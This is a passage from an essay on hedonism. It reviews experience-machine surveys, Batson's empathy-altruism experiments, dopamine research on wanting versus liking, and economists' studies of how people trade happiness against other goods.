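If Nora doubts that the machine would work, the first step of the argument doesn't hold for her, and she could refuse to plug in even if she wanted only pleasure. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused had rejected some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. He thought another 10% had added something to the story, such as that the machine was scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this second count partly unfair, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

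Even if we exclude both groups, most of the remaining participants refused. Out of every 100 participants, 84 refused. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up 44% of those 84, or about 37 people. Excluding them leaves 63 participants, of whom 47, or about three quarters, refused. This correction is rough, since some of the 16 who didn't refuse may also have misunderstood the story, and people don't always give all their reasons. Philosophical training doesn't seem to do much to prevent such errors. Löhr found similar ones among 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the other people who did.

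Some philosophers have worried that Nora wouldn't survive being connected to the machine. Bramble (2016) argued that it might replace her consciousness with a different one. Belshaw (2014) thought that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to be rushing up mountains and writing as well as Proust would find it odd. To prevent this, the machine would have to alter her mind so much that she might no longer be the same person. If Nora believed she wouldn't survive, she could refuse to connect and still be a hedonist, because someone else would get the pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick's story implies that she survives. Readers are supposed to imagine that she does, but they may still doubt it.

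### Status quo bias

In 1994 Kolber proposed reversing the choice by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Anyone who refuses to connect because reality matters more to her than extra pleasure should be willing to leave. De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine. In one version, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and nearly all chose to stay in the machine. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and about half chose to stay.

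The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality in De Brigard's reversed case. It doesn't mention the prison, but that figure fits the prison version, not the Monaco one. The prison result is weak evidence about whether people value reality, since someone may value it highly and still not think it worth a life in prison. The Monaco result is more surprising. Life there would be real and sounds more enjoyable than most people's lives, so a person who wanted only reality and pleasure would probably leave the machine. Those who stayed seem to have been attached to the lives they knew.

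Weijers and De Brigard attribute this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About half should have received the one they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In another study, two groups of electricity customers with different service chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% chose the other group's.

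According to Weijers, people value a gain about half as much as they value avoiding an equal loss. This could make even a hedonist refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine. Suppose Nora's real life gives her 10 units of pleasure a day and the machine would give her 18. If she counts the pleasures she would give up double, she would lose 20 to gain 18, so she refuses. If she were already in the machine, she would lose 36 to gain 10 by leaving, so she would stay. Both choices fit the experiments, even though reality isn't among the things she values. But she would connect if the machine offered more than 20 units a day, and Nozick's machine offers any experience she could want.

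Weijers also devised his own reversed case, the Trip to Reality. You are at a conference when someone tells you that you are in an experience machine and offers you a pill that will return you to reality. You take it and find that reality is a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and your father turns out not to be the man you know as Dad. You can then stay in reality, or return to the machine and forget the trip. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's case, but he gives no figures. The story changes more than the status quo, so someone might go back because the only friends she has ever known are in the machine, even though she would rather they were real.

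If status quo bias explains most refusals, that helps prudential hedonists, because an irrational preference is poor evidence about what is good for someone. It may not help psychological hedonists, whose claim is about what people want, rationally or not. If Nora wants to keep her own life while believing that another would be more pleasant, she wants something besides pleasure. Weijers mentions that people may be cautious about an unfamiliar life because they aren't sure what it will be like, or may simply overvalue what they know. Someone who wanted only pleasure could be cautious for the first reason, but overvaluing the familiar is harder to explain as a desire for pleasure.

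In his 2014 study, Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in an experience machine. She had had most of her enjoyable experiences there, and neither life was more familiar to her. A small majority, 55%, chose the machine for her. When people were asked to choose for themselves, 84% had refused it, which suggests that those answers depended heavily on the status quo. But the new story also gave people a reason to trust the machine, since it had already worked for her. The other 45% chose reality for her even though she would enjoy it less. Their answers count more directly against prudential hedonism than against psychological hedonism, because the question was about which life was best for her.

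### A pill, and lives that feel the same

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill, and the share who refused fell from 71% to 47%. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive. If Nora took it, she would still visit the real Paul and see how ill he was, but she would feel wonderful about it. The drop could be because many people refuse the machine to avoid being cut off from the world, or because they trust pills more than strange machines. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

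Almost half the participants refused the pill too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a different choice, between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation. Nora might not want to feel cheerful at a friend's funeral, even if she fully understood that her friend had died. If so, "my feelings fit what is happening" belongs on her list, separately from contact with reality. But people may also have refused for reasons a hedonist could share, such as fear of side effects.

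Crisp (2006) compared two complete lives that feel exactly the same, which avoids the question of switching. One contains a great novel, scientific discoveries, courage and love, while the other contains only the experience of these things, inside a machine. Shelly Kagan had earlier made a similar comparison without a machine. He described a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one life they do, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist must be indifferent between the two lives in each pair.

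Over 90% of Rowland's participants said that a stranger should choose the real life, but they had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, so anyone who thought so had to choose one. If these people had split evenly, they could have made up at most a fifth of the sample, since half of them would have chosen the machine and fewer than 10% of all participants did. But they may have favored the real life. It was no less pleasant, so even a convinced prudential hedonist might choose it in case hedonism is wrong.

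That kind of caution is harder to explain if someone wants only pleasure for herself. If Nora chose the real life in case it was better for her, she must care about what is good for her even if it turns out not to be pleasure. Still, if she gives up no pleasure by choosing the real life, her choice shows only that reality matters to her somewhat, and it might matter less than one pleasant afternoon.

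Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suggest that people prefer the real life in Crisp's pair for moral reasons, because its discoveries help others and the imaginary ones don't. Prudential hedonists can accept this explanation, but psychological hedonists would first have to show that people want to help others only for the pleasure of it.

### The unpleasant thought of connecting

Hedonists can also say that people refuse because the thought of connecting is unpleasant now. Nora might imagine lying in a machine while Paul is alone in hospital, feel horrified, and refuse in order to stop feeling that way. Nozick thought we should accept a short period of distress for the sake of long-term pleasure. But many people don't. Some avoid the dentist even though going would spare them pain later, and some never overcome their fear of flying even though they would love to see another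 continent.

Silverstein (2000) went further and argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to connect to the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his argument assumes psychological hedonism, which the thought experiment seems to refute, and that hedonists would have to appeal to unconscious desires for pleasure without any evidence that people have them. It accepts that present distress probably explains some refusals. Hewitt (2009) argues more modestly that people can't observe where their immediate reactions come from, so those reactions may not show what they value in itself.

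If Nora refuses to connect because the thought of it is unpleasant now, her refusal supports only the version of hedonism about present feelings, which allows any number of ultimate desires. The version about future pleasure faces the same difficulty as in the two-pill case, since a few minutes of horror would have to matter more to her than years of bliss. We would also need to know why the thought horrifies her. The horror might be a reflex, like some people's fear of needles, or it might result from her desire to be with the real Paul, which is the desire the hedonist is trying to explain away.

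The experiments about strangers are relevant to this reply because participants don't have to imagine being connected themselves. In Weijers's version, 45% still chose the less pleasant life for the stranger. They may have disliked the thought of leaving someone else in a machine, but probably less than the thought of being in one themselves. A more direct test would be to ask people how unpleasant they find the thought of connecting, and check whether those who hardly mind it still refuse.

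### Paying for facts that nobody will learn

Smith (2011) criticised the earlier experiments because the participants were students at English-speaking universities and only imagined their choices. De Brigard's participants were philosophy students, and Weijers's studied marketing or philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses both complaints on the grounds that the experimenters wanted to know whether philosophers had relied on biased intuitions, not what people would really choose. But both complaints are fair when the experiments are used to test psychological hedonism, which is a claim about what people in general want.

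The economists Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte designed an experiment in which participants make a choice with real consequences for someone else, because people who choose for themselves know what they have chosen. *Red or Blue Pill?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023) describes a plan to recruit 1,500 people online. Another participant, called Alex, would receive two economics books, one by Paul Milgrom and one by Al Roth, with either handwritten notes to Alex from Milgrom and Roth or fake notes that nobody could tell from the originals. Participants would know that Alex preferred the originals.

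Alex would also receive a surprise bonus, and participants decided how much of it he should give up to get the original notes. For example, they chose between giving Alex the originals and giving him the fakes plus $5, with the extra money rising in steps to $50. Everyone answered once for the case where Alex would learn which books he had, and once for the case where he never would. Suppose someone values the originals at $10 if Alex will know. If she also values them at $10 when he won't know, his beliefs make no difference to her answer. If she values them at nothing when he won't know, only his beliefs matter to her. If she values them at $4 when he won't know, both his beliefs and having the originals matter to her.

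*What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino, 2024) reports all three patterns. About 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% counted both the facts and his beliefs. According to the abstract in *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024), this last group still saw a benefit in the original notes when Alex's beliefs stayed the same, but a smaller one. So about 71% gave some weight to a fact that Alex would never learn.

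Some of the 42% may have repeated their first answer without noticing that the second question was different. The plan was to include comprehension questions and ask people to explain their choices, which should help identify them. Careless repetition can't explain the answers of the 29%, who gave the originals less value when Alex wouldn't know, but still gave them some.

Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte also varied how likely Alex thought it was that he had the originals, and found that the average participant valued accurate beliefs. Having accurate beliefs could be another entry on the list of properties. If Alex is nearly certain that he owns the originals, giving him the fakes both denies him what he wanted and leaves him with a false belief.

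The AEA RCT Registry entry assumes that people choose for others as they would for themselves. If so, most participants would want the original notes for themselves even if they could never tell the difference, and psychological hedonism would be false of them. But participants may have been following Alex's stated preference, or felt uncomfortable about giving him a fake. The money came out of Alex's bonus and cost participants nothing, so even slight discomfort could have decided their answers. A hedonist would find it harder to explain the same choices if participants had paid a large sum of their own money.

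## Experiments on helping, and the difference between wanting and liking

The participants who chose books for Alex gave up none of their own money. By contrast, in the best-known experiment by the social psychologist Daniel Batson, published in 1981, students could help a stranger only by taking electric shocks in her place.

Batson was testing the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which is that people who feel empathy for someone in need want that person's welfare for its own sake. By empathy he means feelings directed at the other person, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Batson and Shaw (1991) point out in *Evidence for Altruism* that psychologists had long assumed the opposite view, psychological egoism, on which people ultimately want only to benefit themselves. Psychological hedonism is the version of egoism that counts only pleasure and freedom from pain as benefits. A single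 ultimate desire for someone else's welfare would refute both.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

People who feel more empathy tend to help more, but perhaps only because empathy is unpleasant and helping makes it stop. In-Mind's *Altruism* compares an act with two possible ultimate goals to one equation with two unknowns. Experimenters can learn more by changing the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach one of the goals. If people still help, that goal wasn't their ultimate one. For example, an easy exit should make someone less likely to help if she only wants to stop feeling upset, since she can often just leave. If she wants the other person to be all right, leaving doesn't achieve that.

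The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson's team tested this. Each student watched what she took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actor on a recording. After the second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the team gave each observer a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, showing values and interests either very like her own or very different. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

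| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most observers left if leaving was easy, as they would if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. An easy exit did not have this effect when she seemed similar. Each group had only eleven students, so 91% means ten people, but Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with other ways of leaving and another kind of need.

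When Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a lot of empathy helped mainly when it was hard to leave. The team had expected this, because a desire for someone else's welfare can be real and still be weaker than the desire to avoid pain. In a list of properties, a stranger's relief would have some weight for these students, but less than avoiding a series of painful shocks themselves.

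A hedonist can answer that walking out of the room doesn't end the distress. If Nora left Paul in agony, she would go on thinking about him at home. Perhaps the students who felt empathy for Elaine expected the same and helped because only helping would relieve their distress. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to forget the other person. Those who felt empathy helped more than the others, even when they expected to forget easily.

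### Disapproval and guilt

People might also help to avoid looking selfish, and might expect more disapproval when the victim is someone they ought to feel for. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and others asked students to read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then offered them the chance to befriend her. They told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective. For some students, sealed envelopes ensured that neither Janet nor the experimenter would learn of a refusal. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, whether or not anyone would know if they refused.

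That experiment had only 32 participants. *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated it with 280. Neither the instruction to imagine Janet's feelings nor the secrecy significantly changed how much people helped. Students who reported more empathy did help more, and a 2018 online study of 680 people also found strong support for that link. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports a similar gap. In its three experiments with 1,188 participants, attempts to raise empathy had no effect on how well people learned to benefit someone in need.

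The evidence that empathy and helping are linked is therefore stronger than the evidence that empathy causes helping. Generous people might be quicker both to feel for others and to help them. But the replication doesn't support the idea that people help because they fear disapproval either, since secrecy didn't make them significantly less helpful.

Secrecy did matter in an experiment in Japan. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) gave 100 students ¥500 each to divide with a partner, who had supposedly either kept a ¥500 fee or lost ¥400 of it in a lottery. When the partner would learn who had given what, students gave an average of ¥318 after a loss and ¥192 otherwise. When the partner would never know, they gave ¥210 after a loss and ¥229 otherwise, which is no real difference. Yamamoto and Hashimoto conclude that misfortune alone may not make people generous unless others are watching. But students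 whose partner had lost money reported no more empathic concern than the rest, so the experiment may not have tested empathy. Some students may have given more after a loss to look fair, since a student with her own ¥500 fee would have to give ¥450 to end up level with a partner who had only ¥100 left.

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else will know. In 1988 Batson and colleagues gave some participants an excuse for refusing by telling them that most people before them had refused. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when they had this excuse, but those who felt a lot went on helping. In another of these studies, participants who felt empathy were about as pleased when the other person's troubles ended without their help as when they had ended them themselves. If they had wanted the satisfaction of helping, they should have been disappointed not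 to have helped.

### Relief from sadness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should help less. Experimenters led some participants to expect a mood-lifting experience whether or not they helped. Among participants who felt empathy, those who expected the experience helped as often as those who didn't.

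The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found this unconvincing. In *Unto Others* (1998), they pointed out that people are usually sad about something in particular, and that not just any pleasant experience will relieve it. A comedy won't cure Nora's sadness about Paul. She might help him because she wants to stop being sad and thinks that nothing else will work. Batson replied that this was the old distress hypothesis, which the experiments with easy exits had already refuted. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, thinks this reply fails, because someone who expects to stay sad after leaving has no reason to leave.

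May's own objection depends on exactly what the sad person wants. He classifies an ultimate desire by asking whose benefit is an essential part of it. If Liz wants a tennis match that both she and her friend enjoy, and doesn't want this only as a means to her own enjoyment, her desire isn't egoistic, even though she will benefit too. If Nora ultimately wants to feel better through Paul's recovery, his recovery is part of what she wants, so egoism is false of her. For her to be a hedonist, her ultimate desire must be only to feel better, and she must merely believe that helping Paul is the only way to do that.

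Cialdini's team tested that belief by giving participants a placebo and telling them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they wouldn't expect helping to improve it. Empathy then no longer led to more helping, as the sadness hypothesis predicts. When David Schroeder and colleagues tried a similar procedure in 1988, their results fitted Batson's hypothesis somewhat better, though not decisively. Even a clear result for Batson wouldn't rule out hedonism, because the participants might have been thinking of how they would feel once the drug wore off.

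### A sense of oneness

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues suggested that people help those whom they see as partly themselves. Participants chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented their relationship with the person in need, and said how readily they would use "we" for the two of them. In three studies these answers predicted helping, and empathy seemed to add nothing. Batson's team found problems with the methods, and when the team corrected these problems in two experiments, empathy again predicted helping.

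The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what the circles measure. If Sophia saves money at 30 to be comfortable at 70, she is being self-interested, because she is the same person at both ages. Helping someone else would be self-interested in the same way only if the helper believed they were literally the same person. Nora might choose two nearly coinciding circles for herself and Paul, but she doesn't expect to feel less hungry when he eats lunch. Feeling close to someone may well explain why people help, but they could still want that person's welfare for its own sake.

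### What the helping experiments leave open

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this conclusion premature. Many people believe in an all-knowing God who punishes those who ignore others' suffering. Sealed envelopes would hide nothing from such a God, and a believer might take Elaine's place to avoid punishment. Researchers could test this objection by comparing believers with people who expect no divine reward or punishment.

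Cialdini had complained earlier that Batson attacked the alternatives one at a time. Egoists can hold that people help Elaine to escape distress and Janet to escape guilt, so an experiment that rules out one motive may not rule out another. This defence keeps the list of ultimate desires short, but it needs a different explanation for each experiment, whereas concern for the other person explains most of them.

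A student might help Elaine because she thinks it only fair to share the shocks, or because her culture expects people to help. If she wants to uphold fairness or follow the custom for its own sake, then hedonism is false of her, even if she has no ultimate desire for Elaine's welfare. Batson found no clear evidence for or against ultimate desires to uphold moral principles. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has brought rewards before, or because of evolved dispositions. Such helping may not come from an ultimate desire at all, in which case it would add nothing to the list of properties that people prefer.

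Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that toddlers of about 18 months will cross a room, unprompted, to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Rewarding children for helping seems to make them less keen to help. The toddlers may still have learned earlier that helping wins approval, and nobody has tested young children for hidden motives as thoroughly as Batson tested his students.

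Sober and Wilson also reject egoism, but on evolutionary grounds. A parent who wanted only her own pleasure and freedom from pain would help a child in danger only if the danger distressed her and she believed that helping would end the distress. If each of these conditions holds nine times in ten, she helps in 81 cases out of 100. Suppose she also wants the child to be safe for its own sake, and this desire independently leads her to help nine times in ten. She then fails to help only when neither desire moves her to, in about 2 cases out of 100. Natural selection should therefore favour parents with both kinds of desire.

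The argument is weaker if the selfish route hardly ever fails, as with Stich's example of a parent whose belief that caring for a child brings pleasure can't be shaken. In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) find the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and expect more from experiments like Batson's. Those experiments make hedonism less likely, particularly its simplest form, in which people help in order to stop feeling bad. If Batson is right, "other people are well" belongs on many people's lists, but this doesn't show whether knowledge, beauty or freedom belong there too.

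### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, have argued since the late 1980s that one set of brain processes makes an animal pursue a reward and another makes the reward pleasant. They call these "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious.

Rats can't say what they enjoy, so the experimenters watch their faces. When sugar water trickles into a rat's mouth, the rat licks its lips and sticks out its tongue rhythmically. When the liquid is bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Human babies make similar faces. The reactions depend on how good or bad a taste is for the animal at that moment, not just on which chemical it contains. A rat normally gapes at very salty water but licks its lips at it when its body is short of salt, and it begins to gape at a sweet taste that has made it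 ill. These reactions don't prove that the rat feels anything, since rats can make the basic faces even without most of the forebrain.

Rats can apparently lose the drive to get food without losing the pleasure of it. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved among plentiful food without tube feeding. Yet they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar water reached their tongues. This is evidence against the view, once held by many scientists, that dopamine produces pleasure.

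Extra dopamine, by contrast, increased wanting without increasing signs of liking. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mice with a mutation that left more dopamine between their brain cells. These mice ate more, ran faster towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract, but they showed no more signs of enjoying the sweetness. In an earlier experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into part of rats' brains. The rats then pressed a lever for sugar much harder than usual when they received a signal they associated with it, but again their faces showed no extra pleasure.

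A hedonist could say that these animals expected more pleasure than they got. That explanation is harder to apply to an experiment by Shelley Warlow and colleagues (2020). They stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever a rat approached or touched a metal rod that gave it electric shocks. Ordinary rats touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away. Many of the stimulated rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. They had felt the shocks repeatedly, so they had good reason to expect pain.

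Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to people in their 1993 theory of addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a syringe or a street corner. The craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. Many people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that addicts take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. A hedonist would find that explanation easy to accept. Some patients with Parkinson's disease also begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, although they have no withdrawal to escape.

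Craving can be unpleasant, and a hedonist may say that the addict gives in to make it stop. This explains some relapses, but it is less convincing for people who pursue a drug without noticing any effect or craving. In a small 1991 study, Richard Lamb and colleagues found that former heroin users would work for a dose of morphine so low that they rated it no differently from a placebo, though they didn't work for the placebo.

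This evidence shows that behaviour can be driven towards something that gives no matching pleasure, which refutes Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine everything people do. Some cravings also seem to outlast the pleasure that started them. That is a problem for Garson's view that pleasure sustains desires, at least if cravings count as desires.

The consequences for a property list are much smaller. "Wanting" in Berridge and Robinson's sense is a pull towards whatever is in front of a person, not a ranking of world histories. Suppose Nora used to smoke, and the smell of tobacco outside a café makes her reach for a cigarette. She may still rank every history in which she never smokes again above every history in which she does. If so, her craving doesn't put "I smoke" on her list, just as the stimulated rat's behaviour doesn't show that it considers electric shocks worth having.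 Berridge distinguishes these cravings from ordinary desires, which depend on what a person thinks an outcome would be like.

A hedonist can therefore accept the results of all these experiments. She can say that people ultimately want pleasure and freedom from pain, and that an overactive dopamine system makes them act against that desire, as weakness of will does. Her opponents can say the same about a desire for friendship or knowledge. Neither side can infer someone's ultimate desires directly from what that person pursues.

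### One scale for comparing everything

A person who wants many things still has to choose between them. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in *Pleasure: The Common Currency* (1992) that pleasure makes this possible. An animal that is cold and hungry can't look for warmth and food at the same time, so its brain must compare the two needs on a single scale, which Cabanac thought was pleasure.

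He tested the idea by putting motives in conflict. Rats with ordinary food in a warm shelter would still run out into severe cold for something tastier. People walking on a treadmill in a climate chamber rated the pleasantness of the temperature and of the effort separately. When they could adjust one while the experimenter set the other, they tended to choose combinations that gave the highest sum of the two ratings. For instance, a walker who rates the warmth at +2 and the effort at −3 should give up some warmth for an easier slope if the ratings then become +1 and −1, because the sum rises from −1 to 0.

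Neuroscientists have since looked for such a scale in the brain. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012), in *The Root of All Value*, combined the results of thirteen brain-imaging studies. They found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rises with the value people place on different rewards, including food and money. This shared response could allow a person to compare a meal with a sum of cash.

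Neither finding shows that people want the scale itself. A utility function also puts friendship and ice cream on one scale, and nobody wants friends in order to raise a number. Suppose the signal in Nora's brain is stronger when she considers visiting Paul than when she considers going to a concert. The signal may be how her brain registers that she cares more about Paul. If she wanted the signal itself, she should be just as happy with an electrode that produced it while Paul lay alone. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, similarly argues that in studies of helping, activity in a brain area that predicts benefits doesn't show that the person acted for the sake of those benefits, because people foresee many good results that don't motivate them to act.

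The hedonist answers that pleasure differs from a number or a brain signal because people plainly want it for its own sake. They eat sweets that don't nourish them and take hot baths when they are already clean. If people want pleasure, and it also predicts how they trade one thing against another, it seems needless to suppose that they want anything else.

This answer is strongest for the choices Cabanac studied. Warmth, rest and taste matter to people largely because of how they feel, so a sum of pleasures should predict those choices on either hypothesis. The answer is weaker when Nora weighs Paul's recovery against her own comfort. As with Mill's observation about desire, the prospect of his recovery may please her because she wants it, so her pleasure could reflect how much she wants him to recover without being the thing she wants.

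## Measuring how much people care about each item

Economists have tried to find out what people want more directly, by asking them. If Nora says she would choose one option but expects another to make her happier, she seems to care about something besides her own happiness. If she also says how much of one good thing she would give up for another, researchers can estimate how much she cares about each.

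### Choosing against one's own happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative US telephone survey, and 633 Cornell students. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only six hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

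Across all choices, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The disagreements followed a pattern. In Denver, 12% chose the better-paid job although they expected to be happier in the other one, and only 1% did the opposite. Careless answers would have split more evenly. Among students, disagreements were also more common for some choices than for others. These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

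| Students' choice | Chose what they expected to make them less happy | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | None |
| More sleep or more income | 24% | Income |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | The selective college |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 38% | The practical career |

Benjamin and colleagues included the choice about fruit as a check, because little except enjoyment should matter in it. They based the choices about college and career on decisions that students had described as important in their own lives.

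About half of the students predicted only how happy they would feel in the few minutes after choosing. When they chose against their predictions, they could have been giving up a few pleasant minutes for a better future, as a hedonist would expect. But the other students predicted their happiness with life as a whole, and they chose against their predictions just as often, 22% of the time on average.

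A hedonist could also blame mistakes or weakness of will when people's choices differ from what they expect to make them happier. Only 7% of the students said any such difference in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. Benjamin and colleagues also asked people which option they would want themselves to choose, and their main conclusions stayed the same when they used those answers. A better objection is that asking the same people about both choice and happiness invites them to give different answers. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when separate groups did.

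The 83% agreement doesn't show that most people care only about happiness, because the option they expect to make them happier can also be better in other ways. Some Denver respondents chose between a high income and a career that would make them famous after their death, at three different levels of income. On average, 12% went against their predicted happiness at any one level, but 22% did so at one or more of the three. Someone whose choices matched their predicted happiness every time might still go against it at an income level they weren't asked about.

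### What else predicted the choices

The students also said which option would be better for eleven other things, including their health, their family's happiness and their sense of purpose. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices. The other eleven accounted for 21% without it, and all twelve together accounted for 41%.

Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much each prediction mattered when the other eleven stayed the same. One extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale went with 0.46 extra points on a six-point scale of willingness to choose the option. The figure was 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. If the students had cared only about their own happiness, the other figures should have been close to zero.

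Happiness was still by far the best single predictor, as a hedonist would hope, but the calculation may overstate its lead. If a student cares about something the survey left out, such as keeping a promise, and also expects to feel happier for keeping it, the calculation attributes both effects to happiness. The other predictions also mattered more in some serious decisions. For the choice between an interest and a practical career, adding them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%.

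In a small pilot, the same researchers asked students whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades. Some chose the world with these freedoms although they expected to be happier without them, and significantly fewer did the opposite. We would expect this if freedom or fairness were on their property lists.

All of these choices were imaginary. American medical students make a real one when they rank the hospital training posts (residencies) they would accept, because a national matching programme uses the rankings to place them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 of these students shortly after they submitted their rankings (*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, 2014). The students also ranked the posts by how good they expected their lives to be in each, and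 described features such as prestige. The two rankings differed substantially, so the gap between choice and expected happiness isn't confined to imaginary jobs.

### From two thousand candidates to 126

Twelve items chosen by researchers may leave out much of what people want. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, drew a much longer list from philosophers, psychologists and economists, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between bundles of its items. Family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction all ranked high. But the survey described amounts only in phrases such as "slightly more" and "much more", and it didn't ask people how much of each item they already had.

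Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, corrected both weaknesses. They started with more than 2,000 candidate "aspects" of well-being and reported results for 126. They chose some of these because official surveys or earlier research used them, some to cover anything a person might care about, and some, such as getting enough sleep, because people often trade them against other things.

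Each respondent first rated her own life over the past year on each aspect, from 0, the lowest level possible, to 100, the highest. She then chose between small changes from those levels. One question offered an improvement either in "your cultures and traditions being honored" or in "the happiness of your family". Suppose Nora has rated them at 40 and 58, and must choose between raising the first by 6 points and raising the second by 4. If M1 and M2 are her marginal utilities, meaning what one more point of each is worth to her now, she chooses the first when

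M1 × change 1 > M2 × change 2.

If a point is worth M1 = 1 unit for traditions and M2 = 3 units for her family's happiness, then 6 points for traditions are worth 1 × 6 = 6 and 4 points for her family's happiness are worth 3 × 4 = 12, so she chooses her family's happiness. Researchers have to work backwards from her choice, inferring that M2 is more than 6/4 = 1.5 times M1. If she would also rather have 8 points for traditions than 1 for her family's happiness, M2 must be less than 8 times M1. More questions narrow the range.

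People don't answer so many questions consistently, so Benjamin and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for errors and gives more weight to people who make fewer errors. The model also lets marginal utilities differ from person to person. Their main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people, or about 640 each.

### What came out on top

A typical respondent valued one more point of "your children's health" about 67 times as much as one more point of the average aspect. This estimate uses only parents' answers. For standard survey measures such as "how happy you feel" and "how satisfied you are with your life", the ratio was between 1.6 and 2. In conference slides about the study, Benjamin and colleagues listed the ten highest-ranked aspects, all of which concerned family or loved ones. The health of a partner came second, the health of parents and siblings third, and the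 survival of the people who have mattered most in one's life fourth.

Benjamin and colleagues also had software sort the aspects by their wording alone. It produced fourteen groups, including these:

| Group | Average marginal utility (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
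| Social trust | 0.21 |

The figure of 67 is less reliable than the order. Every change in the survey was between 1 and 8 points, so no single question could show that one aspect mattered more than 8 times as much as another. The larger ratios come from the statistical model's assumptions and from linking comparisons. For example, if A is worth about 6 times B and B about 8 times C, then A is worth about 48 times C. We also can't easily know what respondents imagined. Nora could picture feeling 4 points happier more easily than having the important people in her life 4 points more alive.

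The order barely changed when each aspect was measured against its usual spread among respondents instead of in points. The estimates also correlated with answers to simpler questions, at 0.84 with people's ratings of how important each aspect was to them and at 0.93 with their ratings of how much they would give up for it. But these ratings came from the same pool of respondents, so anything that distorted the estimates could have distorted the ratings too.

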